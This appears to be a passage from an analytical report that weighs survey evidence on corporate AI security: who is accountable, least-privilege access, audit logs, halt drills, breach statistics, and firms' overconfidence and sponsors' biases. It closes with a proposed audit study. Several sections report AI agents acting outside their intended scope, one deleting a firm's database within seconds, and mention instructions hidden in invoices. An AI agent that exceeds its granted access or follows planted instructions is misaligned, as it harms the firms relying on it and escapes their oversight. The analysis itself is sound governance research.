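Policies also need an owner. Security specialists Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu asked over 300 security professionals who was accountable for decisions about AI security. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) reports that the CISO or central security leadership was primarily accountable at fewer than half of the organisations. One in eight respondents said that several leaders shared accountability with no primary owner, and about as many said that their organisation had not settled it yet. In early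 results from an ISACA (2026) survey, 20% of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm.

### Controls that firms have installed

Fewer firms have put technical limits on their agents. Enterprise Management Associates (EMA) surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for Cequence, which sells protection for AI agents. Only 32.7% gave their agents least-privilege access (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). When an agent acted, 34.2% checked whether it was authorized to take that action. The rest relied on standing permissions, periodic reviews or access that the agent inherited. Cequence adds that some of those standing permissions are never reviewed.

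Firms can't limit agents they don't know about, and 47% of EMA's respondents lacked a reliable inventory. Unapproved tools are even harder to track. In Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 750 people for the software company AvePoint, 17.6% of organisations did not know whether employees were using unapproved generative AI tools, up from 6.3% a year earlier. Firms may have lost track of whether their staff use such tools, or more firms may have realised that they never knew.

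Zeltser and Yu asked about *dedicated* controls, those a firm set up for a particular AI asset. Firms least often had these for the three things an agent depends on: the software that connects the model to its tools, the data passing through the agent as it works, and the identity it acts under. Respondents most often named the data and the identity as their biggest worry.

An asset without a dedicated control can still be protected, however. Respondents most often secured AI with general-purpose tools they already had, and least often with products made specifically for AI security. The invented firm's supplier list and payment cap are ordinary features of payment software that would work equally well on a careless clerk. If the firm took Zeltser and Yu's survey, it might report no dedicated control for its agent's actions, even though these two features control them well. Surveys that cover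 only dedicated AI controls can therefore make firms look less protected than they are.

### Controls in daily use

About half of firms say they can reconstruct what their agents have done. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports that 49% of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers surveyed could see and audit every action an agent takes. EMA's survey asked a different question and got a similar result: just over 46% of respondents could not easily produce a complete record of one agent's activity over the previous 30 days. This agreement makes the estimate more believable, although both surveys depend on what respondents think their logs contain. A firm could test its logs better by picking one old action and trying to trace it.

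Human approval is becoming less common. In the survey Zorz describes, 70% of respondents now let AI take actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. The research company Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 business decision-makers at firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue about five kinds of AI. For each kind, between 54% and 59% said it could act within defined rules without routine review or complete whole processes with no approval (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). ISACA found that people approve most AI actions beforehand at 36% of organisations, review selected ones afterwards at 26% and step in only after an alert at 11%. One in five respondents did not know how people oversaw AI at their organisation.

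A firm does not necessarily lose control by requiring fewer approvals, and it may well be safer if it replaces clerks' approval of routine payments with a payment cap. The autumn surveys leave some doubt about how often firms make that exchange. About a quarter of Zorz's respondents named an explicit definition of what the agent may do as one of their two main controls for AI, fewer than chose any other option. Because each person could name only two, some of the others may have such a definition but consider it less important. But 62% of respondents also agreed that they had deployed AI tools before setting up the right safeguards.

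Firms are often slow to respond to a misbehaving agent. Among EMA's respondents, 32.2% could automatically detect and contain an action outside an agent's remit within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Whether hours are too slow depends on the task. The invented firm holds its payments until the end of the day, so a response within a few hours would be fast enough, but PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, too quickly for a response that takes hours.

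### Controls that firms have tested

Firms are less likely to test controls than to have them in writing or in operation. ISACA found that 12% of respondents worked at organisations that had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. IANS asked CISOs more broadly whether they had tested their AI security at all, and 29% said they had.

It is unclear how many organisations have a halt process that they do not test. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Adoption Outpaces Safety Policies, Leaving Organizations Exposed to Cyber Risk* reports that 20% of organisations in the same ISACA poll have some sort of process. If that includes the 12% that test theirs, most organisations with a process do test it, and the bigger problem is that so few have one. If the 20% are a separate group, 32% have a process and most of them have not tested it. Another 39% of respondents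 did not know whether a documented process existed.

ISACA also asked how long a halt would take after a security incident. Of all respondents, 56% did not know, 32% thought it would take an hour or less, and 7% thought it would take longer. But only 12% had a documented process with regular tests, so at least 20% of respondents gave the one-hour estimate without having such a process.

The 56% figure is less alarming than it looks because the poll included auditors and privacy specialists who would never have to stop a system themselves. They may not know the answer even when an engineer at the same firm does. It is more useful for a firm to check whether the people on duty know, which they can only if they have tried stopping the system.

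### Why the figures differ

The surveys question different people about different firms, and many of the organisations that pay for them or comment on them sell a remedy:

| Survey | Who answered | Date | Sponsor or other interest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSIT | 2,112 UK businesses, chosen at random | August to December 2025 | UK government |
| ISACA | Over 3,400 specialists worldwide, 681 of them in Europe | 6–22 February 2026 for the European part | ISACA, which sells AI training and credentials |
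| Netskope | 1,253 cyber security professionals | Published April 2026 | Netskope, a security vendor |
| EMA, in Mascellino | 202 technology and security leaders | Reported September 2026 | Cequence, a security vendor |
| Zeltser and Yu, in Zeltser | Over 300 security professionals | Opened July 2026, published September | The two specialists, who also promote their own framework |
| Zorz | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Reported October 2026 | Zorz's article quotes an executive of Illumio, a security vendor |
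| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers at large firms | Reported November 2026 | Pogorelec's article quotes the head of Avanade, a technology consultancy |

The surveys covered different kinds of firms, which probably explains most of the difference between DSIT's 24% and the specialists' two-thirds. A firm that employs a CISO is already unusual. According to the SANS Institute (2026), a security training organisation, Zeltser and Yu recruited by open call, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI security are likely to be more interested in it than their peers. A larger sample would not correct this. EMA's 202 respondents would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points if EMA had drawn them at random, but that margin would not include error caused by leaving some people out.

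Survey answers also depend on the respondent's job. In a 2026 survey by SANS Institute, half of leaders believed that their organisation had a formal AI programme, but practitioners disagreed. Surveys of leaders alone will therefore tend to find more controls than surveys of the people who run them. DSIT warns that respondents like to present their employer well, so self-reporting may also raise the count. The vendor Rubrik Zero Labs found that 23% of leaders claimed complete oversight of their agents, but it called its own self-reported figures "undoubtedly high".

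Sponsors push survey results in the opposite direction. A company that sells agent security benefits from findings that agents are insecure, and it chooses which questions to ask and which answers to put in the headline. Its findings may still be accurate, but they are more trustworthy when a disinterested survey agrees with them. The evidence on written policy and tested halts comes mainly from ISACA and IANS, which sell training, credentials or research rather than security software. The evidence on least privilege comes largely from vendors, so the true share of firms that practise it could differ noticeably from a third.

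Despite these problems, the levels fall in the same order across the surveys. Among organisations with security specialists, about two-thirds have a policy, roughly a quarter to two-fifths have technical limits on what AI can access, and between an eighth and a third have tested anything. The share that uses a control is harder to place in this order because it varies so much from one control to another.

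### Whether a policy or certificate indicates practice

Two of the surveys covered both whether organisations had a written rule and whether they enforced it. In EMA's survey, 86.7% of organisations required each agent to have its own identity, but only 54.5% enforced the rule, or about 63% of those that had it. The other 32.2% did not enforce it consistently. In ISACA's survey, 18% had and enforced a rule that staff must disclose their use of AI in work products, and another 20% had the rule but did not enforce it consistently, so only about 47% of the organisations with the rule enforced it.

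Respondents' own answers suggest that a written AI rule has roughly an even chance of being enforced consistently. Christopher Steffen of EMA, who wrote the report for Cequence, said the gap is "between what's written down and what's enforced." A written policy is still some evidence of practice, since a firm without a rule has nothing to enforce, but an insurer or customer who treats it as proof will often be wrong.

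In Zeltser and Yu's survey, respondents whose organisations had not settled who was accountable were about twice as likely to report no dedicated control for any AI asset as those whose CISO was accountable. The undecided group was small, and a firm that takes AI security seriously would probably both appoint an owner and install controls, so the appointment may not explain the difference.

Management researchers call it *symbolic adoption* when a firm adopts a standard to satisfy outsiders but leaves its daily work largely unchanged. They have studied it in standards such as ISO 14001, for environmental management, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security. Customers can quickly check a certificate but can't easily check how the firm works, so a firm that cares only about winning contracts will do the least it takes to get certified.

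In DSIT's interviews, organisations gave both this motive and more practical ones for seeking Cyber Essentials, a UK government-backed certificate that covers five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and software updates. A small business was looking into certification purely because clients asked for it. A charity that had never found the standard very useful was considering the more demanding Plus version as "a means to an end", because insurers had begun to ask for it. Other firms valued the process itself, including a medium-sized business that found security gaps it might otherwise have missed.

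A missing certificate is also weak evidence that a firm lacks the controls. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas, but only 5% said they held the certificate. Among large businesses, the figures were 70% and 35%. Another 18% of all businesses did not know whether they held any of the certificates in the survey, even though Ipsos had asked for the person most responsible for cyber security. If these businesses do hold a certificate, it is unlikely to guide anyone's daily work.

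The strength of a certificate as evidence depends on what the assessor does. Cyber Essentials Plus adds an external technical assessment, and one large property company told DSIT's interviewers that it requires Plus from new suppliers because it is "not just self-reported". An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the firm's process for managing AI, not how well any one control performs, so a customer has reason to check that it covers the agent in question and to ask for the results of the last halt drill.

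### IBM's figure on breaches and access controls

If controls at any level reduce harm, firms that have them should suffer fewer or smaller losses. The best-known statistic on this comes from IBM's annual study of data breaches (IBM, 2025), for which the Ponemon Institute studied 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Of these, 13% reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of that group lacked proper AI access controls.

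It is tempting to conclude that access controls prevent nearly all AI breaches. But the 97% can't show any effect without the rate among organisations that had no AI breach. If 97% of those also lacked the controls, having them made no difference. The size of the apparent effect is

relative odds of an AI breach = (97 ÷ 3) ÷ (*U* ÷ (100 − *U*))

Here *U* is the percentage of organisations *without* an AI breach that lack the controls. The result compares the odds of a breach without controls to the odds with them, so 1 means no difference. With invented values of *U*, the same 97% can support almost any conclusion:

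| Organisations without an AI breach that lack controls | Odds of a breach without controls, relative to with them |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 22 times as high |
| 90% | 3.6 times as high |
| 97% | The same |
| 99% | A third as high |

The number of cases is also small. About 78 of the 600 organisations (13%) had an AI-related breach, and about two of those (3%) reported proper controls. If two more had reported them, the share without proper controls would have fallen from 97% to 95%, and every ratio in the table would have dropped by about half. IBM noted that organisations with an AI-related breach were a small part of the sample.

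### What the 2026 edition adds

The next edition covers 602 organisations, again all victims of data breaches, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). IBM (2026) announced in July that more than 20% had reported a breach that targeted AI models or applications. Of these, 92% lacked proper access controls, according to Joos's *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (2026). The fall from 97% in the previous edition does not necessarily mean that attackers are getting past better controls, because the two editions studied different organisations and the earlier figure was based on few cases.

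This time the data allow a rough comparison of breach rates with and without access controls. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* reports that only 40% of organisations in the study used any access controls on AI models, or about 241 organisations, while 361 used none. If 20% of the sample had an AI breach, that is about 120 organisations, of which about 110 lacked proper controls and ten had them. If the two questions measured the same thing, 4% of the organisations with controls had an AI breach, compared with 30% of those without, which would be a very large effect.

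The questions did not measure the same thing, however. An organisation can have access controls and still lack *proper* ones, and people are more inclined to call a control inadequate after it has failed. The result depends heavily on how many of the 110 had some access controls that they judged to be poor:

| Organisations among the 110 that had some access controls | AI breaches among the 241 with controls | AI breaches among the 361 without |
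| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 (4%) | 110 (30%) |
| 38 | 48 (20%) | 72 (20%) |

If about a third of the 110 had controls of some kind, the effect disappears. The 2026 figures are therefore consistent with access controls preventing most AI breaches or preventing none.

Even a clean comparison of firms with and without controls could mislead, because the firms differ in other ways. In DSIT's survey, large businesses have far more controls than the smallest ones, yet 69% of them reported a breach or attack in the past year, compared with 42% of the smallest. Large firms attract more attackers and, as DSIT suggests, are probably better at noticing an attack. For AI, the bias could go either way, since the firms with the most AI controls may also run the most agents.

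In the AI breaches IBM studied, the weak points were mainly in the systems around the AI. *「2026年データ侵害のコストに関する調査レポート」日本語版を公開* (2026), IBM's Japanese announcement of the study, attributes 27% of these breaches to compromised programming interfaces, applications or plug-ins, and another 27% to badly configured cloud services. Restricting who may query a model does not prevent a breach through cloud storage left open to the internet.

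### What insurers' records could add

Insurers can measure the effect of controls better than IBM can, because they have records of customers who never suffered a breach. DSIT found that 47% of UK businesses have some insurance against cyber risks, mostly as part of a wider policy. If an insurer asked every applicant about AI access controls, it could later compare claim rates for those with and without them. Some organisations told DSIT's interviewers that they needed Cyber Essentials to get an affordable policy. That suggests insurers see some value in basic controls, but the pricing does not measure the controls' effect and was not specific to AI.

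Claims data would also have problems. Applicants describe their own controls and can get a lower premium by overstating them. Insurers also tend to investigate only after a claim, so they would discover controls that existed only on paper mainly at firms that suffered losses. That would make controls look more effective than they are, as hindsight might in IBM's study. An insurer could avoid this bias by inspecting a random sample of customers when they take out a policy.

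Most incidents would also never reach an insurer. The median cost that UK businesses reported for their most disruptive breach or attack was £0, and only 5% reported £4,000 or more. Claims would therefore provide little information about everyday failures but a good deal about the rare, expensive ones, which matter most to a small firm's survival.

Controlled tests, such as the sandbox comparison by Kim and colleagues, give stronger evidence that access limits can work, because they run the same agent with and without the limits. The difference in results therefore cannot come from the kind of firm involved. However, these tests only measure attacks stopped in a laboratory. They do not show how much money the limits save a firm, where staff may have switched the sandbox off.

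A firm can collect some of the missing evidence itself by investigating what its controls block. Suppose the invented firm's payment system refuses 40 payments to unknown accounts in a year, and staff find that 36 were legitimate payments blocked because of mistakes in the supplier list and four were attempted frauds of £600 each. The supplier list prevented £2,400 of losses, provided no other control would have caught the four frauds. It also delayed the 36 legitimate payments, and the firm should weigh those delays against the losses prevented.

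## Whether firms confident in their AI security apply the controls

Most firms say in surveys that they are confident in their AI security, but few test their AI controls. Some of these firms may be right to be confident. A firm is *overconfident* if it is more confident in its security than the evidence about its controls or results supports, so showing overconfidence requires measuring both the firm's confidence and its security.

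### Three kinds of overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence*, a 2008 psychology paper by Moore and Healy, separated three errors that researchers had all been calling overconfidence. *Overestimation* is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes they got five quiz questions right when they got three. *Overplacement* is an exaggerated belief that you are better than others. *Overprecision* is being too certain that your beliefs are accurate. When researchers asked people questions such as how long the Nile is, and had them give ranges they were 90% sure contained the answers, fewer than half of the ranges contained the right answer.

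The invented firm's finance director could make all three errors:

| Kind | In the invoice example | What would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overestimation | The director believes the clerk catches 70% of the errors in the queue, but the clerk catches 14% | A test with planted errors |
| Overplacement | The director believes the agent is safer than those of most similar firms, but it is average | The same test at the other firms |
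| Overprecision | The clerk catches 35 of 50 planted errors, and the director is 95% sure that the true rate is between 68% and 72%, though the test supports only 56% to 81% | A record of how often the director's ranges turn out to be right |

The first two errors often go in opposite directions. Moore and Healy's explanation is that people have imperfect information about their own performance and even worse information about everyone else's, so both estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand. In simplified form:

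estimate = *w* × prior expectation + (1 − *w*) × evidence

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is less reliable. Suppose a firm expected itself and its competitors to pass 60 of 100 security checks each, but each would pass only 40. If *w* is 0.5 for its own performance, it estimates 50 and overrates itself by ten. If *w* is 0.8 for its competitors, it estimates 56 for them and wrongly concludes that it is behind. On easy tasks, people instead underrate their own performance but think they are better than others.

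Securing AI agents is new and difficult, so on this theory many firms will overestimate their security even if they are not vain or careless. Better evidence, such as the results of a halt drill, should bring their estimates closer to the truth.

None of the surveys below reports how firms ranked themselves against others or how often their estimates proved correct, so the surveys can show at most overestimation.

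### What the ANS totals imply

The IT services company ANS surveyed more than 2,000 senior IT decision-makers in the UK. According to ANS's *AI Readiness Secured*, 85% believed they had invested enough in security to support safe AI adoption, while 42% were taking a proactive approach to security. Milburn (2026), in *Are UK organisations overconfident in AI security readiness?*, described the 42% as those who proactively built security into their AI projects. ANS called the gap between the two figures overconfidence.

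If the same people answered both questions, the totals limit how many firms can be confident without building security in. Among 100 such firms, 85 are confident and 42 build security in, but the two groups could overlap in different ways:

| Overlap between the groups | Confident, builds it in | Confident, does not | Not confident, builds it in | Not confident, does not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
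| As small as possible | 27 | 58 | 15 | 0 |
| What chance would produce | 36 | 49 | 6 | 9 |
| As large as possible | 42 | 43 | 0 | 15 |

At least half of the 85 confident firms do not build security in. The number is between 43 and 58 (51% to 68%), depending on how much the two groups overlap.

Confident firms do not necessarily do worse than others. Among the 15 firms that are not confident, the share that builds security in could be anything from 0% (the bottom row) to 100% (the top row). Confidence is a good sign in the bottom row, where every firm that builds security in is confident, and a bad sign in the top row, where every firm that is not confident builds security in. The totals fit both rows equally well, so telling them apart would require a breakdown of the second answer by the first.

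The same is true within finance. Financial Reporter's *Financial services firms under-investing in AI security, new research warns* gives ANS's finding that 83% of financial firms were confident in their AI security and 47% built security in. Between 43% and 64% of the confident firms therefore did not build security in, and the share among the other firms could again be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

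ANS's two questions are also hard to compare, because one is about money and the other about attitude, and neither is about a particular control. When ANS asked what role security played in AI strategy, 37% of respondents called it a compliance requirement, an unnecessary cost or non-essential, according to SME Today. A bank that has excellent controls because a regulator insists on them might well call security a compliance requirement.

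Kyle Hill, ANS's chief technology officer, said that many businesses wrongly assume their existing security measures extend to AI. Some do, such as an ordinary payment cap, but a spam filter will not stop an instruction hidden in an invoice. ANS also counts it as a weakness that only 39% plan to spend on securing AI model training, but a firm that rents its model may not do any training.

### Agents with more access than they need

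Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* reports that 94% of the 202 leaders EMA surveyed for Cequence were confident their agents did not have more access than they needed, but only 33% practised least privilege, which means limiting agents to the access they need. Depending on how far the two groups overlap, between 65% and 71% of the confident firms did not practise it.

Some of these firms could still be right that their agents are secure. TechInformed reports that 38% of all respondents used broad standing access that they reviewed periodically. A firm that reviews access carefully might end up with roughly the right permissions, but it has weaker grounds for confidence than a firm that granted narrow access from the start.

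Many of these firms appear to have been overconfident. SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* reports that 65% of respondents had seen an agent act outside its intended scope. Nearly 29% had suffered a measurable impact, such as exposed data or disrupted operations, while 36% had caught the problem in time. Only 6% were not confident. Even if all of that 6% had suffered an impact, about 23 of every 94 confident firms, or roughly a quarter, had too. A few may have narrowed their agents' access since then, which would justify their confidence today.

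This is the best evidence of overestimation in any of the surveys. It still cannot show whether confident firms are worse than the rest, because the remaining 6% is only about 12 of the 202 respondents. The 94% also includes people who were only "somewhat" confident. They had already admitted some doubt, so it seems harsh to call them overconfident if that doubt turns out to be justified.

### AvePoint's confidence paradox

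AvePoint's survey (2026) compared respondents' confidence with their security incidents, not with the controls they applied. Of the 750 respondents, 82.7% were "very" or "extremely" confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data. Yet 72% of the very confident and 62% of the extremely confident had experienced an AI-related unauthorised access incident in the past year. AvePoint also reported that 89.5% of all organisations had a security breach related to generative AI.

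At first glance, these figures undermine the supposed paradox. If 89.5% of all firms had a breach but only 62% to 72% of confident firms did, confident firms were much less likely than average to have one.

The original report by Osterman Research rules out that reading, because the figures measure different things. The 62% and 72% refer to unauthorised access incidents. The 89.5% is the share of firms that had at least one of eight kinds of "breach". The most common kind, at 40.1%, was an AI assistant producing inaccurate, untrustworthy or altered content, so a chatbot's wrong answer can count as a breach.

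A short calculation confirms that the measures cannot be the same. Of every 100 firms, 50.5 were very confident and 32.1 extremely confident, so the number of confident firms with an unauthorised access incident is

50.5 × 0.72 + 32.1 × 0.62 ≈ 56.3

Anywhere from none to all of the other 17.4% of firms could have had such an incident. The share of all firms that had one is therefore between 56% and 74%, well below 89.5%.

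Osterman Research does not give the incident rate among those 17.4 less confident firms, so its figures don't show whether confident firms fared better. Confident firms averaged 68%, and they fared better only if the rate among the others was higher.

In the only comparison the report allows, the share of firms that had incidents was ten percentage points lower among the extremely confident than among the very confident. If the samples were random, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in a hundred, given about 240 and 380 respondents in the two groups. Osterman Research's own figures therefore point away from its suggestion that confidence "may be functioning as a risk indicator".

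It is also unclear what respondents counted as unauthorised access. AvePoint's later summary of the Osterman Research survey describes the confident firms as "breached anyway", but only 4.1% of respondents reported an unauthorised party accessing their generative AI tools, and 18.5% reported an assistant leaking sensitive data. Agents may account for much of the gap between that description and these figures, since about half of respondents said an agent had improperly exposed or retained sensitive data. An agent that shows an employee the wrong salary file is a real failure, but few people would think of that when they read that a firm had been breached.

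### Whether good controls justify confidence

Firms might be confident because their security is good, and the IANS survey of 113 CISOs gives this explanation some support. *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that CISOs with mature AI security programmes put their present risk at an average of 3.7 on a ten-point scale, while those with immature programmes put it at 7.8. We would expect a difference in this direction if CISOs knew roughly how well protected they were.

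But the CISOs were rating their own programmes, and an optimistic CISO may rate the programme as mature and the risk as low when neither is true. The survey shows that the two opinions go together, but it doesn't show that either matches what an auditor would find.

Confidence about the future had different sources. IANS also asked how CISOs felt about managing AI risk over the next 24 months:

| What the CISO reported | Optimistic CISOs | Pessimistic CISOs |
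| --- | --- | --- |
| Controls the AI security budget | 81% | 50% |
| Senior leaders understand AI risk fairly well or better | 80% | 48% |
| Clear ownership of AI governance | 74% | 40% |
| Security team uses AI effectively | 70% | 38% |
| Fully staffed security team | 41% | 9% |

IANS says that the difference between confident and anxious CISOs "isn't more controls". Nick Kakolowski, its research director, was surprised that feelings about today's risk had little bearing on confidence about tomorrow's. That seems reasonable, because a CISO with money, staff and an attentive board can add missing controls later. An insurer should therefore ask a confident CISO whether the confidence is about today's risk or tomorrow's. The two groups total 113 people, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

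A survey of over 650 senior security leaders also lends the explanation some support, although its publisher drew the opposite conclusion. The Purple Book Community's *State of AI Risk Management 2026* (2026), from a network of security professionals, found that 86% of organisations claimed a complete inventory of their AI. Of those, 57% also admitted to shadow AI, as did 59% of all the organisations. The rate among organisations that did not claim a complete inventory, *x*, follows from these figures:

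0.86 × 57% + 0.14 × *x* = 59%

This gives *x* ≈ 71%, or between 65% and 79% allowing for rounding. Organisations that claimed a complete inventory were thus less likely to report shadow AI than those that did not. As with IANS, though, the same person at each organisation gave both answers, and someone who believes the inventory is complete has less reason to suspect that anything is missing.

The headline of ArmorCode's *The Purple Book Community Releases New Research* (2026) reports that 90% of firms claim visibility into their AI and 59% have shadow AI. The 59% includes firms that only suspect unapproved tools as well as those that have confirmed them. Only the suspicions conflict with a claim of full visibility, because a firm has to see a tool to confirm it. Of the 300 leaders in CultureAI's *Perceived control ≠ real control*, 72% said they could see AI use and 65% still found shadow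 AI. Finding shadow AI may be a sign that the monitoring works.

Even so, more than half of the firms that claim a complete inventory also say they have shadow AI, so a customer can learn little from the claim about whether anyone controls those tools.

### Whether leaders see less than the people running the systems

Senior people might be confident because they are further from the problems. In May 2026 the security vendor Heimdal (2026) surveyed 500 IT professionals in the United States and 500 in the UK. It reported that 29% of American executives thought their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of mid-level practitioners. In the UK the figures were 18% and 11%.

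The survey behind Heimdal's *The State of AI Risk Management for IT leaders* (2026) did not match executives with their own staff. Heimdal used Pollfish, a platform that finds individual respondents through their phones and computers, with quotas for country, role and seniority. This method does not support the claim in Heimdal's announcement that the divide is "inside the same organizations", or the report's description of the American practitioners as reporting to the executives.

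Heimdal did not screen respondents by company size, and small companies have more executives per employee than large ones, so the two groups may work at different kinds of firm. If the executives came mostly from small companies with two or three AI tools, they could have good reason to be more confident than an engineer at a bank with hundreds of them.

The percentages also count only people who were *very* confident, so the other 93% of American practitioners did not necessarily think the risk was out of control. Heimdal's full report gives much stronger statistical support for the UK's seven-point gap than for the 22-point American gap. Heimdal has probably swapped the two results, unless the British groups were far larger.

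The SANS Institute's survey of leaders and practitioners asked a more factual question: whether their organisation had a formal AI risk programme. Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* reports that half of 57 senior executives said it did, compared with 36% of 536 practitioners. If the two groups had worked at the same firms, some of them would have been mistaken. However, with only 57 executives, the 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points, nearly as large as the 14-point gap. Practitioners may also not know about a programme that exists on paper, although SANS argues that such a programme cannot be governing much.

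Two surveys found the same pattern, which makes it fairly likely that leaders are more confident than their staff. It is less clear which group is right. Heimdal admits that it cannot tell from its survey, but still advises firms to plan on the staff's answer. That is the more cautious choice, and staff know things that leaders miss, such as which alerts nobody reads. But an engineer who works on failures all day may not know that another department has a payment cap that limits the damage they cause.

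ANS, EMA and the Purple Book Community all surveyed senior people. If the gap is real, those people's staff would probably have reported less confidence.

### Whether better monitoring finds more incidents

Firms that look harder for failures will find more of them, which can make a well-run firm look worse than a careless one. In a hypothetical example, 80% of firms with poor logs have an incident in a year, but only half of those notice it, so 40% of the whole group report one. Among firms with good logs, 50% have an incident and 90% of those notice it, so 45% of the group report one, even though fewer of them had an incident.

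Many firms do miss incidents, as the title of ISACA's *A third of European organisations don't know if they have been hit by an AI-powered cyberattack* indicates. This makes AvePoint's results especially hard to interpret. If 80% of both confident groups had an incident, but the very confident noticed 90% of theirs and the extremely confident only 78%, the survey would have produced almost exactly the 72% and 62% that it did. The most confident firms would then appear to have fewer incidents only because they noticed a smaller share of them.

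The Purple Book Community's findings on software may have a similar explanation. Among organisations that had confirmed flaws from AI-written code in their live systems, 92% said their tools detected such flaws effectively, compared with 83% of all organisations. The Purple Book Community asks how the flaws got through if the tools work. One answer is that firms with good tools are more likely to confirm flaws that firms with poor tools also have but miss.

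That only partly defends the tools, because a flaw found in a live system has been found late. TechInformed's *Seven in 10 firms see AI code flaws in production* says the report reaches the same conclusion about timing and describes its own findings as directional rather than precise. A firm that is confident in the sense that its tools eventually find flaws can be right about that and still be badly exposed.

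In Heimdal's survey, 56% of UK teams with full visibility into their organisation's AI use named data leakage as a top concern, compared with 27% of teams with no visibility. This may be compatible with the IANS finding that mature programmes go with lower perceived risk, because a mature programme can presumably stop leaks as well as see them. Heavy users of AI in the same survey were nearly twice as likely as light users to be very concerned, and also the most likely to say their tools were ready. Worry may often be a sign that a firm uses a lot of AI, and only weak evidence that its controls are poor.

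### Whether confidence leads to neglect

Confidence might also cause weak security. A quotation in Cequence Security's announcement calls the 92% confidence in governance frameworks "a trap", on the grounds that confident organisations stop looking for problems and let their checks lapse. This is plausible, since people check an AI system's output less carefully when they trust it, and managers may do the same with security controls.

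Researchers would have to follow firms over time to show that confidence makes them careless, and these surveys all measured confidence and practice at a single moment. A confident firm that lacks least privilege may have become careless after it became confident, or it may be confident because it has never looked at its agents' permissions.

Osterman Research's survey gives some reason to doubt that confident firms stop trying to improve their security. It found that 95.5% of organisations had done something in the past year to address security concerns about agents. Even if the 4.5% that had done nothing were all confident firms, at least 94% of confident firms must have acted. The most common steps were adding human checks on agents and training employees, though either can be nearly worthless if done badly. Firms may also have become confident because they had just added a control.

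Confidence could also do harm even if a firm keeps all its controls in place. A firm that trusts its safeguards may let its AI agent make larger payments or handle more sensitive data. Its controls would look the same in a survey, but each failure would do more harm. Nobody appears to have measured this effect, and it may matter more than neglected controls.

Neglect currently has the weakest support of the four explanations. There is some evidence that confidence follows controls, and some that it is higher among leaders, but both depend on people's own accounts of their firms. Differences in monitoring could distort any comparison that uses incidents.

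### What the sponsors sell

Nearly every organisation behind these surveys would benefit from the finding that firms are overconfident. ANS sells security services for AI adoption. Heimdal's report matches four AI risks to four Heimdal products. ArmorCode, which partnered with the Purple Book Community, sells a platform that combines the results of separate security tools. Their survey found that having too many separate tools makes it harder to fix the right problems. AvePoint sells a product for managing AI agents, and its report recommends products of that kind.

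IANS and Artico Search present their survey as an alternative to vendors' research because it relies on CISOs. But IANS sells research and advice to CISOs, and Artico Search recruits security executives, so both have reason to welcome the finding that optimistic CISOs have full teams and control their own budgets.

Commercial interests seem to have influenced what the sponsors counted more than what respondents said. Cequence's 94% includes respondents who were somewhat confident, which raises the figure for confidence. The Purple Book Community adds suspected shadow AI to confirmed cases, and AvePoint counts inaccurate content as a breach, which raises their figures for failure. Each choice widens the headline gap between confidence and failure. The sponsors published enough detail for readers to see this, and the lower limits of 51% for ANS and 65% for Cequence hold regardless of the sponsors'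 interests, if respondents answered both questions honestly.

### A study that would settle the question

No academic study appears to compare firms' confidence in their AI security with controls that an independent auditor has tested. Such a study would be expensive but not difficult to design.

Researchers would begin with a random sample of firms that run AI agents, including small ones. Volunteers would not do, since firms that fear an audit would stay away. At each firm, an executive, the head of security and someone who runs the agents would separately answer three questions about ten named controls:

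1. How many of the ten would pass a test tomorrow?
2. Out of 100 similar firms, how many would do worse than yours?
3. What range are you 90% sure contains your firm's score?

The answers would measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision in turn. Auditors who had not seen the answers would then test the controls in operation, giving no credit for a written policy. They might try to cancel an agent's key within five minutes, request a payment to an unknown account, ask staff to reconstruct an old transaction and plant errors in the review queue.

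In Moore and Healy's theory, poor information makes the weakest firms overrate themselves and the strongest underrate themselves, even if everyone reasons well. Sorting firms by audit score would therefore make the worst ones look deluded whether or not they were. A fairer test is to take all the firms that predicted eight passes and check whether they averaged eight.

To separate the four explanations, the researchers would need to return a year later, and the results would differ as follows:

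| Explanation | What the study would find |
| --- | --- |
| Good controls justify confidence | Firms that predict more passes do pass more tests |
| Leaders see less than operators | At the same firm, the executive's prediction is further above the audit score than the operator's |
| Better monitoring finds more incidents | Firms that detect more of the auditors' planted faults also report more real incidents |
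| Confidence leads to neglect | Of two firms with the same first score, the more confident one has the lower score a year later |

More than one of these could be true. Even the last result would leave some doubt about cause, because confident firms may differ in other ways, such as having a new manager. The researchers could reduce this doubt by telling a randomly chosen half of the firms their scores straight away and the other half at the end. If overconfident firms improved more when they learned their scores early, false confidence had probably been holding them back. For ethical reasons, the auditors would have to tell every firm about any urgent danger at once, which would slightly weaken the comparison.

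The number of firms a study would need depends on what share of them are confident. Suppose 60% of confident firms and 40% of the others would pass a particular test. Researchers would need about 200 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level if half the firms were confident. They would need about 380 if 85% were confident, as in the ANS survey, and nearly 900 if the share were 94%, Cequence's figure. Asking a short screening question first and then auditing equal numbers from each group would be cheaper.

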